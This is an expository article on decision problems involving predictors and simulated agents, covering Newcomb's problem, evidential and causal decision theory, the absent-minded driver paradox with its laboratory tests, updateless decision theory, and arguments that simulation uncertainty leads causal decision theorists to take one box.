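# Decision Problems in Which Agents Are Simulated, and the Limits of Self-Prediction

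## Background: Newcomb's problem, decision rules and agents as programs

Decision theory studies how an agent, meaning whoever or whatever makes a choice, should choose when the result depends partly on things outside its control. In most textbook cases those things, such as the weather, a coin toss or the price of wheat, have nothing to do with how the agent thinks. In a smaller family of problems, another party predicts what the agent will do and acts on the prediction. That party may be a person who has studied the agent, a program that runs a copy of the agent's code, or an opponent whom the agent is also trying to predict. In many of these problems the same choice is computed both by the agent and elsewhere, and the standard decision rules differ on how the agent should take the other computation into account. These problems also raise the question of whether an agent can find out what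 it will choose in fewer steps than choosing takes. The usual starting point is Newcomb's problem.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published it in 1969. *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (Nozick, 1969) asks readers to imagine a being and to suppose they have enormous confidence in its power to predict their choices.

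An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and keeps whatever is inside. A predictor, which is a person or program that acts on a forecast of the agent's choice, has already prepared the opaque box. It put in the million if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this and knows that the predictor is usually right, but does not know the forecast.

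| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026) sets out the problem's conditions in detail, some of which matter later. The predictor belongs to the physical world and does not look into the future. The agent has ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes. The predictor must also be equally accurate for people who take one box and people who take two, which a good overall record does not guarantee. If 99 people in 100 take both boxes, a predictor who forecasts two-boxing for everybody is right 99% of the time, yet every one-boxer gets nothing. Nozick also ruled out coin-tossing by stipulating that the opaque box stays empty if the predictor foresees that the agent will choose at random.

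People disagreed about Newcomb's problem from early on. In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Gardner published a count of the first 148 letters from readers of *Scientific American*. Eighty-nine favoured taking only the opaque box and 37 favoured taking both. The other 22 either proposed some form of cheating or thought that the conditions or the predictor could not exist.

### Two rules, two answers

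Under both standard rules, the agent maximises expected utility. Utility is a number that represents how much the agent values an outcome (here we can use dollars), and expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The rules differ in which probabilities they use.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses probabilities conditional on the act. It recommends the act that would be the best news. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, the figure that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use. Then:

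- one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Anything that the act cannot influence keeps the same probability whichever act the agent considers. The box is already full or empty, so let *p* be the probability, whatever it is, that it is full:

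- one-boxing: *p* × $1,000,000
- two-boxing: *p* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000 = *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of *p*. It also yields $1,000 more in each column of the table, so decision theorists say that it *dominates* one-boxing.

The conflict arises even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. With accuracy *R*, EDT favours one-boxing when *R* × $1,000,000 is greater than $1,000 + (1 − *R*) × $1,000,000, which simplifies to *R* > 0.5005. A smaller prize raises this threshold only slightly. If the opaque box can hold only ten times what the transparent one holds, Neal puts the break-even point at 55%.

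A story in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* makes the case for two-boxing intuitive. A friend has seen inside the opaque box and will signal which choice would pay you more. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full. You know her advice before she gives it, so it is hard to see why you should wait for it, or why it matters whether she exists.

One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million, while nearly everyone who takes two leaves with a thousand. Causal decision theorists accept these figures but deny that they show one-boxing is rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, they hold that the problem is odd and rewards irrationality. The textbook compares one-boxers with business-class passengers, who are richer than economy passengers, but not because they fly business class.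 Yudkowsky and Soares think this misdescribes the predictor, who pays based on the action it forecasts, regardless of how the agent reasons, so any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box.

The two camps disagree about how the choice is linked to the forecast, and an example from Nozick still helps to explain the disagreement. A man knows that one of two men is his father, but not which. One of them carried a gene that kills its carriers in their middle thirties and also inclines them to scholarship. The man would prefer graduate school to professional baseball, but he picks baseball because an academic career would be a sign that he has the gene. Nearly everyone finds this absurd, since his parentage does not depend on his career. Nozick concluded that a mere correlation between an act and a state of the world gives no reason to set dominance aside. Yudkowsky and Soares agree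 about cases of this type (theirs concerns smoking) but deny that Newcomb's problem is one of them, because a reliable predictor, unlike a gene, has a model of the agent's reasoning. Their reply is strongest when the predictor literally runs the agent, and fairly weak when the predictor only knows how different sorts of people tend to choose.

### Agents as programs

In the original story, the agent is a human being and nobody can say exactly how the predictor works. Formal treatments often replace the person with a deterministic program. The program takes an input, carries out a sequence of elementary operations, called *steps*, that its code and input completely determine, and returns an output such as "one box". Computing effort means the number of steps, not seconds, so a faster machine does not change how much effort a choice takes.

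The same code run on the same input goes through the same steps and returns the same output, on any machine and at any time. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and an accurate model of it to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so will the other, and no signal needs to pass between them. A predictor that correctly runs the agent's code on the same input as the agent is therefore right every time.

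This precision creates a problem, which Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. A deterministic program produces exactly one output in a given situation, so to compare its options it has to consider what would follow from outputs it will never produce. EDT calculates the probability of a state given an act by dividing the probability of both together by the probability of the act. If the act certainly will not happen, its probability is zero and the result is undefined. An agent that knows in advance that it will two-box therefore cannot evaluate one-boxing, and it takes both boxes however much money is at stake. To compare its options, an agent that follows EDT has to be at least partly uncertain about what it will choose.

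CDT has a different difficulty, which arises because it varies the agent's act while holding fixed everything the act does not cause. When two copies of a program that uses CDT play against each other, each considers what would happen if it did one thing and its duplicate did another. This cannot happen, because both run the same code on the same input. Defenders of CDT do not regard this as a mistake, because one copy's act has no effect on the other's.

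### Actions and policies

An action is what the agent does in one situation. A *policy* is a rule that fixes an action for every situation the agent could face, including those that never occur. With two possible observations and two possible actions there are four policies, and each additional possible observation doubles the number. The code of a deterministic program defines a policy because it determines the response to every input. In the standard Newcomb problem the agent sees nothing informative before it chooses, so choosing a policy is equivalent to choosing an action.

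They differ when the agent observes something that depends on a forecast. In a blackmail case from Soares and Fallenstein, a researcher has the source code of a wealthy trading program and can predict its behaviour perfectly. He also has a computer virus that would cost both of them at least $150 million unless the program pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is quite sure that the program will pay.

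Once the virus is out, paying costs $100 million and refusing costs at least $150 million, so an agent that evaluates only this action pays. But refusing is the better policy. An agent whose policy is to pay will face the threat and lose $100 million, while one whose policy is to refuse will never face it and will lose nothing, because the researcher sees from its code that it would refuse and doesn't release the virus.

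The advantage depends on the researcher predicting well and letting the prediction deter him. If the virus arrives anyway, the refusing agent loses at least $50 million more than it had to. Defenders of CDT can accept much of this. An agent following CDT would pay to bind its future conduct before anyone reads the code, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a similar concession about Newcomb's problem, that it can be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box even if one-boxing is irrational. The dispute is over whether an agent that made no such arrangement beforehand should now act as if it had.

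### Three ways to predict a program

*Simulation* means running another program step by step to obtain its output. A predictor that simulates needs the agent's code and the input the agent will receive, and it takes roughly as many steps as the agent does, plus some overhead. Of the three methods, only simulation involves a second run of the agent. An agent that knows it faces such a predictor must therefore allow that its current deliberation may be the run inside the predictor.

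A predictor can also prove something about the agent. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), a paper on games between programs that receive each other's source code, starts from an agent named CooperateBot, which ignores its opponent's code and returns C for "cooperate". Without running CooperateBot, a predictor can prove from its code that it returns C on every input. Such proofs can be far shorter than the run they describe. If CooperateBot first counted to a trillion and then returned C regardless, a simulation would take over a trillion steps, but the proof would need only a few more lines. A proof that copies out the agent's run step by step is a borderline case, because it is also a simulation, written in another notation.

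The remaining method is to extrapolate from statistics. The predictor puts the agent in a category and forecasts whatever members of that category have usually done. This method doesn't copy the agent's reasoning, and it fails for agents who are unusual for their category. It can also undermine Newcomb's problem if the agent knows how her category usually chooses. Neal discusses a story in which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy, and such students nearly always take both boxes. If the contestant knows this, she can infer that the opaque box is empty before she decides. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about the box, so EDT's argument for one-boxing fails. Neal maintains that better-designed categories avoid this problem and give forecasts well above the break-even accuracy. He thinks the agent should take both boxes in such cases,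 and that nearly perfect prediction of a human being would require simulating the person's thoughts.

### Formal theories and proof search

Some agents in this field choose by searching for proofs, which requires an exact definition of proof. A formal theory consists of axioms written in a precise language and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and checking one is mechanical. Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard theory of the whole numbers, with axioms for addition, multiplication and induction. It can also describe programs, because numbers can encode a program's code and the steps of its run. If a program stops with a certain output, PA proves that it does, because the record of the run can be converted into a proof. ZFC, the set theory in which mathematicians can carry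 out nearly all ordinary mathematics, is stronger than PA because it proves every statement about numbers that PA proves and some that PA does not.

A machine can list every theorem of such a theory. It goes through all finite strings in order of length, checks whether each is a valid proof, and prints the last line of each valid one. Every theorem appears eventually, but nobody can say in general how long to wait for a particular statement, and a statement that has no proof never appears. A program with limited time therefore checks only strings up to some maximum length.

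A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, which makes it useless for prediction. A theory is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, but some consistent theories are not sound. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that PA, if it is consistent, cannot prove its own consistency (ZFC can prove that PA is consistent, but not that ZFC is). Adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA therefore produces a theory that is consistent but not sound. An agent that relied on this theory could act on a proof of a false statement.

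Each case after the first adds one feature to the one before. The first involves a forgetful driver who makes the same decision at two places, and the last involves two programs that simulate each other.

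## The absent-minded driver: one decision made at two places

A driver sits in a bar and plans his way home along a highway with two exits. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, which is worth 4. If he drives past both, he spends the night in a motel at the end of the highway, which is worth 1. The two intersections look alike, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other. He knows all of this before he sets out. Piccione and Rubinstein introduced this problem in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) and called it a paradox.

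The driver uses the same decision procedure at two places, and he cannot tell which place he is at while using it. An agent that might be a predictor's simulation has the same difficulty, so the case is relevant to problems with simulated agents even though it contains no predictor or simulation.

In game theory, an agent has *imperfect recall* if it loses information it once had. *Absent-mindedness* is the special case in which an agent can face the same decision twice on one path without being able to tell the two occasions apart. Absent-mindedness does not require a bad memory. Piccione and Rubinstein note that someone might remember every intersection perfectly and still fail to work out that the current one is the seventeenth. The agent could also be an organisation that must give the same instructions to staff at different posts, an interpretation they take from a 1957 paper by Isbell.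 They rule out notes and other memory aids.

### The plan made at the bar

Suppose first that the driver cannot randomise. He can plan either to always exit, which yields 0, or to always continue, which yields 1. Neither plan gets him home, so the best he can do is plan to continue.

When he reaches an intersection, he knows that he would have driven past the first one, so he thinks he is equally likely to be at either. Exiting now seems worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is better than the motel. He wants to change his plan, although his preferences are the same and he has learned nothing, since he was certain in the bar that he would reach an intersection. But if he exits whenever he reaches an intersection, he would have exited at the first one. He must therefore be at the first one now, where he should continue, which was his original plan.

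Randomising helps him. If he tosses a coin at each intersection, he gets home a quarter of the time and his average payoff is 1.25. If he tossed a coin once in the bar, he would take the same action at both intersections, and his average payoff would be only 0.5. Isbell had shown that randomising during the journey can beat every fixed plan only when the agent is absent-minded.

Let *p* be the probability of continuing at each intersection. A trip can end in three ways:

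- he exits at the first intersection, with probability 1 − *p*, for a payoff of 0
- he exits at the second, with probability *p*(1 − *p*), for a payoff of 4
- he passes both, with probability *p*², for a payoff of 1

The expected payoff is 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*². Its slope, 4 − 6*p*, is zero at *p* = 2/3, where the payoff is 4/3. The best plan is therefore to continue with probability 2/3 at each intersection.

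### The same calculation at an intersection

Game theorists call the time in the bar the *planning stage* and the time at an intersection the *action stage*. At the action stage the driver needs a credence, or degree of belief, about which intersection he is at. Over 300 trips with *p* = 2/3, he reaches the first intersection 300 times and the second 200 times. Of these 500 visits, 3/5 are to the first intersection, so 3/5 seems a reasonable credence that he is there.

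Suppose that he now reconsiders *p* and assumes that whatever he picks will apply from here on. If he is at the first intersection, his choice is worth 4*p* − 3*p*², as before. If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4 − 3*p*. Weighting these by 3/5 and 2/5 gives

8/5 + (6/5)*p* − (9/5)*p*²,

which is highest at *p* = 1/3. By this calculation, keeping to the plan is worth 1.6 and switching to 1/3 is worth 1.8. Yet a driver who continues with probability 1/3 on every trip averages only 1, no more than he would get by never exiting.

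The calculation goes wrong because it applies the change of plan from now on but not to any earlier intersection. The credence of 3/5 assumes that the driver used *p* = 2/3 until now. If arriving at an intersection makes him switch to 1/3, it would have done so at the first intersection too, and the right credence would be 3/4. The best choice is then *p* = 1/2, which changes the credence again. Repeating the calculation replaces *p* with 2/3 − *p*/2 each time and converges to *p* = 4/9.

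Piccione and Rubinstein call a strategy *time consistent* if an agent whose beliefs fit the strategy would never prefer a different one for the remainder of the problem. The only time-consistent strategy here is to continue with probability 4/9, which has an expected value of about 1.19. Adjusting the credence therefore removes the circularity but does not lead the driver back to the plan worth 4/3.

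### Changing only the present exit

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that the considerations at the two stages differ but deny that there is a paradox. They hold that a driver at one intersection decides only what to do at that intersection. He should take his behaviour at the other as given, while recognising that he reasons the same way at both.

Suppose the driver expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other intersection and has credence 3/5 of being at the first. Then:

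- exiting now: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5
- continuing now: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

The two actions are equally good, so every mixture of them is equally good and he has no reason to depart from the plan. This is true only when the probability of continuing is 2/3. If he expected to continue more often than that, exiting now would be better, and if he expected to continue less often, continuing now would be better.

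Because the driver is indifferent, he has no reason to depart from the plan, but no positive reason to follow it either. By his own reckoning, he would lose nothing by exiting, provided that he kept to 2/3 at the other intersection. This is a general feature of equilibria in which players randomise. The requirement that the same reasoning hold at both intersections singles out 2/3.

The reply holds the driver's other decision fixed, as CDT does with the act of a duplicate. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, makes the separation explicit. He argues that a properly formulated problem never presents one agent with the same decision twice on one path. In his version there are two agents with the same interests, each equally likely to be the one at the first exit. If they continue with probabilities *p* and *q*, the expected payoff is 2*p* + 2*q* − 3*pq*. Each is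 indifferent exactly when the other continues with probability 2/3, so the only equilibrium in which both behave alike is the driver's best plan. (An equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither agent can improve by changing its own.)

Gilboa's game has other equilibria, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Their average payoff is 2, because half the time the agent who continues comes first and the other then takes the exit home. A single driver cannot achieve this, because he would have to follow a different strategy at each intersection and has no way to know which one to follow.

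Piccione and Rubinstein had already worked out the calculation with the driver's choice at the other intersection held fixed, and thanked Aumann for his help with it, but they do not accept that it is the only correct analysis. In their reply to critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask why a driver should regard a change of mind as a single event that is no evidence of what he will do in identical circumstances a few minutes later. They also think the puzzle is strongest when the driver cannot randomise. In that case, holding the other choice fixed gives no stable answer, because he should exit at this intersection if he expects to continue at the other, and continue here if he expects to exit there.

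Their reply includes a version in which a program computes the rational strategy for all problems like the driver's, and he runs it at each intersection. He can then type "Y" to carry out its answer, or "N" to replace the program with one that continues with some stated probability from then on. If the program is rational, it seems that he should always type "Y". But if its answer is 2/3 and he believes that he typed "Y" at any earlier intersection, then an offer to switch to 1/3 looks better to him, by the calculation given earlier. Here he can decide for both exits, so the objection that he controls only the present one does not apply. But the offer still looks better because of his belief about what he typed earlier. A driver disposed to accept the offer would have accepted it at the first intersection, and would average 1.

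Piccione and Rubinstein regarded commitment to the best advance plan as the normative rule, but they declined to say which reasoning at the intersection is right. They thought both assumptions about the other exit had some appeal but neither was valid in every case. They also mentioned the more radical option of no longer maximising expected utility at the intersection. In Leonard Savage's standard theory, the states that an agent is uncertain about do not depend on what it does. "Being at the second intersection" violates this condition, because the driver gets there only by continuing at the first.

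### Why credences should follow the number of visits

The calculation supports the plan only if the driver's credence in being at the first intersection is 3/5. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a rule that divides the probability of each complete trip equally among the intersections on that trip. Under the plan, one trip in three ends at the first exit and the other two pass through both intersections, so this rule gives the first intersection a credence of 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3. Exiting is then worth 4/3 and continuing 5/3, so the driver would abandon the plan even when treating the chance of exiting at the other intersection as fixed.

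A betting argument counts against this second rule. Suppose a fair coin decides whether an agent will pass one place or two identical-looking places. At each place, someone offers a bet that pays the agent $1.10 if this is the one-place trip and costs $1 otherwise. The second rule gives the one-place trip a credence of ½, so the agent accepts every time. It gains $1.10 on a one-place trip and loses $2 on a two-place trip, so on average it loses 45 cents per trip. Counting visits gives the one-place trip a credence of 1/3, and the agent declines. Piccione and Rubinstein nevertheless had no firm view on which rule was right. The argument shows which credence suits bets that arise at every visit, as the driver's own decision does.

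In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) describe a bet that looks bad before the journey but good during it. A car continues with probability ½ at each of two intersections. A lottery ticket costs $30 and pays $100 if the car passes both. Before the journey, the chance of this is ¼, so a ticket is worth $25. But a forgetful passenger who buys one at every intersection gains $5 a trip on average. A ticket bought at the first intersection loses $5 on average, while one bought at the second, which the car reaches half the time, gains $20. If we count visits, the passenger's credence of being at the first intersection is 2/3, so a ticket is worth about $33, which is more than its price.

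This explains an oddity that Grove and Halpern noticed. In the bar, the driver values his plan at 4/3, but at an intersection he values the same plan at 1.6 and would refuse an offer of 4/3 to stop. The values differ because 4/3 is an average over trips, while 1.6 is an average over visits to intersections, which counts trips through both intersections twice. Aumann and his colleagues consider the driver consistent because he does at the intersections what he planned to do there.

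### From the best policy to a stable choice

The agreement at *p* = 2/3 is an instance of a general result that Piccione and Rubinstein prove. If an agent follows the best policy it could have adopted in advance, then at any decision it reaches with positive probability, no available action has a higher expected payoff than the actions the policy uses. The result requires that the agent's credences about where it is be proportional to the expected number of visits to each place, and that the agent assume it will follow the policy on every other occasion.

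The driver's case shows why. Suppose he raises *p* by a small amount at both intersections:

- At the first, which he always reaches, continuing instead of exiting gains (4 − 3*p*) − 0.
- At the second, which he reaches with probability *p*, it gains 1 − 4 = −3.

Adding these gains, with the second multiplied by *p*, gives 4 − 6*p*, the slope of the planning payoff. At the action stage the driver weights the same two gains by his credences, 1/(1 + *p*) and *p*/(1 + *p*), which gives (4 − 6*p*)/(1 + *p*). The two results always have the same sign, because they differ only by the factor 1 + *p*, the expected number of visits, which is positive. So if no small change in the plan would improve the expected payoff, no change of action at a single visit would either.

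The converse fails because the action stage never considers changing both decisions together. Suppose the driver gets a payoff of 1 at the first exit, 0 at the second and 2 for passing both. The best policy is always to continue, which yields 2, but always exiting is also stable. A driver who expects to exit at every intersection knows that he is at the first, where exiting yields 1. If he continued, he would expect to exit at the second and get 0. Continuing with probability ¼ is also stable, since exiting and continuing are both worth 4/5 at the action stage, but it is the worst policy, with an average payoff of 7/8.

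The same failure occurs without absent-mindedness. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, an agent chooses left or right, forgets its choice and then chooses again. Choosing right both times is best. But an agent that expects to choose left the second time does best to choose left the first time, so choosing left both times is also stable. Reasoning at the action stage can confirm a good policy but may not find one. Aumann, Hart and Perry accept this and say that an absent-minded agent can coordinate its decisions only at the planning stage.

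In an intermediate proposal from Battigalli's *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (1997), the agent may revise its present action and also what it will do at later decisions that the original plan would never have reached. Every optimal strategy passes this stricter test, but so do some inferior ones. The limit on revisions reflects the idea that an agent cannot notify a later self who expects the original plan of a change. Piccione and Rubinstein object that an agent may be able to send orders even when it cannot send information. An officer in the field, for example, might be unable to describe the enemy's position to the artillery but still able to tell it to fire.

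### Laboratory tests

Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, thought that standard experimental methods could not make people absent-minded, so they tested Gilboa's game with pairs of people instead. Both members of a pair received the same payoff, and each made the decision at one exit without knowing which. Deck and Sarangi (2006), in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, report that when Huck and Müller's players repeatedly changed partners, their behaviour came close to the equilibrium that matches the driver's best plan. When they kept the same partner, they settled on one player exiting and the other continuing. The second result illustrates a difference between two people and one forgetful driver, who has no partner to divide the roles with.

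Deck and Sarangi tried to produce real forgetting by dividing people's attention. Students in busy places such as the student union had five seconds to respond to both a road map and a letter-matching task, shown together on a handheld device. Each map appeared twice, and the first choice applied to the first exit and the second choice to the second. A substantial number of participants behaved in line with the paradox. In the planning part, however, participants could choose only one action for both exits, so they could not express a randomised plan.

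In *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, Levati, Uhl and Zultan removed this limitation in an experiment with 144 students in Jena in 2009. Participants filled an imaginary urn with 100 balls marked "exit" or "continue", and a computer drew from it. In the planning stage, one urn served both intersections of a map. In the action stage, each map came up twice among 144 decisions, and participants filled a new urn each time. For half of the participants, the choice made at a map's first appearance always applied to the first intersection. For the rest, the computer assigned the two choices to the intersections at random, so participants who remembered a map still could not tell which intersection they were deciding for.

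Ten of the payoff combinations had the structure of the driver's problem. In all ten, and in all four versions of the experiment, participants gave "continue" a lower average probability in the action stage than in the planning stage. The action-stage average was 69% of the planning average where the order was natural and 85% where it was random. On a map with payoffs of 0, 40 and 10, which are the driver's payoffs multiplied by ten, participants in one version put the probability of continuing at 78% when planning and 44% when acting. The theoretical optimum was 67%.

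The gap is in the direction that Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation predicts, but participants may not have been reasoning that way. Those who guessed that they were at the second exit continued less often, even when their guess was no better than chance. Levati and colleagues infer that people sometimes act as if they knew where they were. All participants also completed the planning stage first, so the order of the stages may explain part of the gap. The experiment is good evidence that people depart from their plans in such situations, but it has no bearing on whether they should.

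### Following the plan instead of recalculating

Wei Dai (2009) brought the problem to the forum LessWrong in a post titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*, the same title as the paper by Aumann, Hart and Perry. Dai asked why they had not recommended a simpler approach, in which the driver remembers or recomputes the best plan at each intersection and carries it out. He suspected that this seemed too obvious to publish, or too alien to describe human rationality. Economists were also not thinking about an AI that could adopt any decision rule.

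Some of the first commenters tried to repair the calculation at the intersection by letting the credence vary along with *p*. The driver then maximises (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*), which peaks near *p* = 0.53 instead of 2/3. One of them identified the fault as double counting, because a trip through both intersections has only one payoff but the formula counts it once for each decision. Another used the rule that divides each trip's probability among its intersections, and got about 0.58. Changing the credence rule does not help if the driver still maximises an average over visits.

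Dai's own solution represents the whole trip as a program that calls the driver's decision procedure twice, giving it a separate random string each time. The procedure can be deterministic, since different strings can produce different outputs. It finds the rule with the highest average payoff over all pairs of strings, and it returns "exit" for one third of the strings. This is updateless decision theory (UDT), which chooses the policy that looks best before any observation and then follows it. The calculation doesn't use a credence that the driver is at the first intersection. Dai acknowledged in the comments that this was not a very satisfying account of what the driver should believe, even though it led to the right decision.

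With the original payoffs and a way to randomise, UDT and the method of Aumann, Hart and Perry both yield a 2/3 probability of continuing, so the case gives no practical reason to prefer one to the other. They differ when the driver cannot randomise. Under UDT he then continues and accepts the motel, while under the other method no choice is stable. They also differ for the payoffs 1, 0 and 2, where UDT selects only the policy worth 2 and the other method also allows two worse ones.

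## Newcomb's problem when the predictor simulates the agent

If the predictor in Newcomb's problem makes its forecast by running a copy of the agent, the agent is in much the same position as the absent-minded driver. While deliberating, the agent cannot tell whether it is the real agent, whose choice determines which boxes are taken, or the copy, whose choice determines what the predictor puts in the opaque box. Several writers have argued that this uncertainty gives even a follower of CDT a reason to take one box.

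### The argument and the sum

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2005), in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, offered the argument as a way to one-box without believing that the future affects the past. He imagines an agent who pinches himself to prove that he is real, which proves nothing because his simulated double does the same. Neal made a similar argument the following year and returned to it at length in 2026.

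An agent that follows CDT has to consider two cases:

- If it is the real agent, the boxes are already filled and one-boxing costs it $1,000.
- If it is the simulation, one-boxing causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. The real agent then collects the million, whether it takes one box or two.

Two-boxing therefore no longer dominates. Let *c* be the agent's credence that it is the simulation, and suppose that in either case it wants the real agent to end up with as much money as possible. The expected gain from one-boxing is

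*c* × $1,000,000 − (1 − *c*) × $1,000.

At *c* = ½, the expected gain from one-boxing is $500,000 − $500 = $499,500. The gain is zero at *c* = 1/1001, so the agent should one-box if it thinks the probability that it is the simulation is higher than that. The argument uses only ordinary causation, since the simulation runs before the predictor fills the box.

EDT also recommends one-boxing here. Neal calculates the advantage of one-boxing under EDT as $999,000 × *R*, where *R* is the predictor's accuracy. For a nearly perfect predictor, this is about twice the advantage under CDT, because under CDT the agent counts only the effect of its own choice, while under EDT it also treats that choice as evidence that the other instance will one-box. Each instance contributes $499,500, so the two together contribute $999,000.

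### A predictor that simulates only sometimes

*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends the argument to less reliable predictors. ("Ex ante" means before the problem begins, and "anthropics" is reasoning about which observer one is.) One example is a predictor that is right 75% of the time, which could work by tossing a fair coin. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the opaque box if the simulation one-boxes. On heads, it fills the box with probability ½ without running a simulation.

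A one-boxer finds the box full with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 0.75, and a two-boxer finds it full with probability 0.25. Before the game begins, the expected payoff is $750,000 for one-boxing and $251,000 for two-boxing.

The two rules considered for the driver give different credences for the agent being the simulation. There is one instance of the agent on heads and two on tails. Dividing the 1/2 probability of tails equally between its two instances gives a credence of 1/4. Counting instances, as the driver counted visits, gives 1/3, because the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails and the simulation are equally common over many trials.

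Both credences are far above 1/1001, so CDT recommends taking one box under either rule. The expected gain from one-boxing is $249,250 at a credence of 1/4 and about $332,667 at 1/3. Only the second gain fits the advance calculation, in which one-boxing is worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000, a difference of $499,000. Each trial has 1.5 instances of the agent on average, and 1.5 × $332,667 is about $499,000.

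With other payoffs, the choice of rule affects the decision. Suppose the transparent box holds $400,000. In advance, one-boxing is still worth $750,000, while two-boxing is worth $650,000. An agent with a credence of 1/3 calculates that one-boxing gains it about $67,000 ($333,333 − $266,667). An agent with a credence of 1/4 calculates that one-boxing loses it $50,000 ($250,000 − $300,000), so it takes both boxes and receives $100,000 less on average than if it had one-boxed.

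### How far the method generalises

Cooper and colleagues ask whether suitable credences can reconcile CDT with the best advance policy in every problem where something in the world depends on the agent's policy. One of their examples is a Prisoner's Dilemma between Dorothea and her twin Theodora. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Theodora has to decide twice, and a drug prevents her from remembering the first time. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times.

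Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³. The same formula would hold if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, copied the majority's choice with probability 5/6, and otherwise did the opposite. On that model there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea's credence that she is simulated is 6/7.

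With these credences, CDT endorses the best policy, cooperating with probability of about 0.88, which has an average payoff of about 2.19. "Endorses" here means that an agent who expects to follow the policy sees nothing to gain from acting differently on this one occasion. But CDT also endorses always defecting, which has an average payoff of about 2.08, and cooperating with probability 0.36, which has the lowest average payoff of any available policy, about 1.68.

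Not every dependence is equivalent to a set of simulations, so Cooper and colleagues also give a method that works without them. The agent assigns some credence to "being" each thing that depends on its policy. This credence is proportional to the product of how often that thing is expected to act and a weight that reflects how its behaviour responds to small changes in the policy. They prove that CDT then endorses a policy exactly when no small shift towards any action would raise the average payoff calculated in advance. The best policy always meets this condition.

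The proof requires the dependence to be smooth, meaning it has a well-defined slope at every policy. Nozick's stipulation that the box stays empty if the agent chooses at random violates this condition, because the chance of a full box drops from one to zero as soon as the agent is less than certain to one-box. Cooper and colleagues also prove that if jumps are allowed, there is a problem in which no reasonable credences lead CDT to endorse the best policy. By "reasonable" they mean that the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to situations that cannot arise. The proof also requires whatever depends on the agent's policy to randomise independently each time it acts, and they show that this condition is necessary.

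The theorem shows that suitable credences exist, but it gives less support for holding them. In a second version of the twins' case, which no finite set of simulations reproduces exactly, Dorothea has a credence of 5/6 that she is Theodora, even though Theodora need not be running any copy of her. This credence is hard to regard as an ordinary belief about where she is. It has a much more natural meaning when the predictor actually simulates the agent.

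### Why Neal's answer depends on the method of prediction

Neal defends CDT throughout, but he recommends different choices for different predictors. If the forecast comes from statistics about categories of people, he takes both boxes. He argues for this with an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone, filling the box for all participants if most of the population would one-box and for none otherwise.

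Suppose you know that either 80% or 20% of the population would one-box, but not which, and you think you are typical. Your own choice is evidence about the majority, so EDT recommends one-boxing. But if anyone finds a million, everyone does, so those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. Neal thinks individual forecasts based on categories have the same causal structure, but a more complicated one. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, whose choices might reflect their religion, the books they have read or their relatives. If you knew exactly which of these influences linked your choice to the forecast, you would take both boxes. Since this holds for any of the influences, he concludes that you should also take both when you don't know which ones are at work.

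The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, rejects a similar inference. He argues that your act is a sign of what is in the box before you learn the common cause but not afterwards, so these are different problems and may have different answers. Neal replies with a case in which a lesion causes cancer and also affects which decision rule people use. Someone following EDT would apparently pay to find out whether they have the lesion and then smoke regardless of the answer, which Neal considers clearly irrational. His reply relies on an intuition that a committed follower of EDT need not share.

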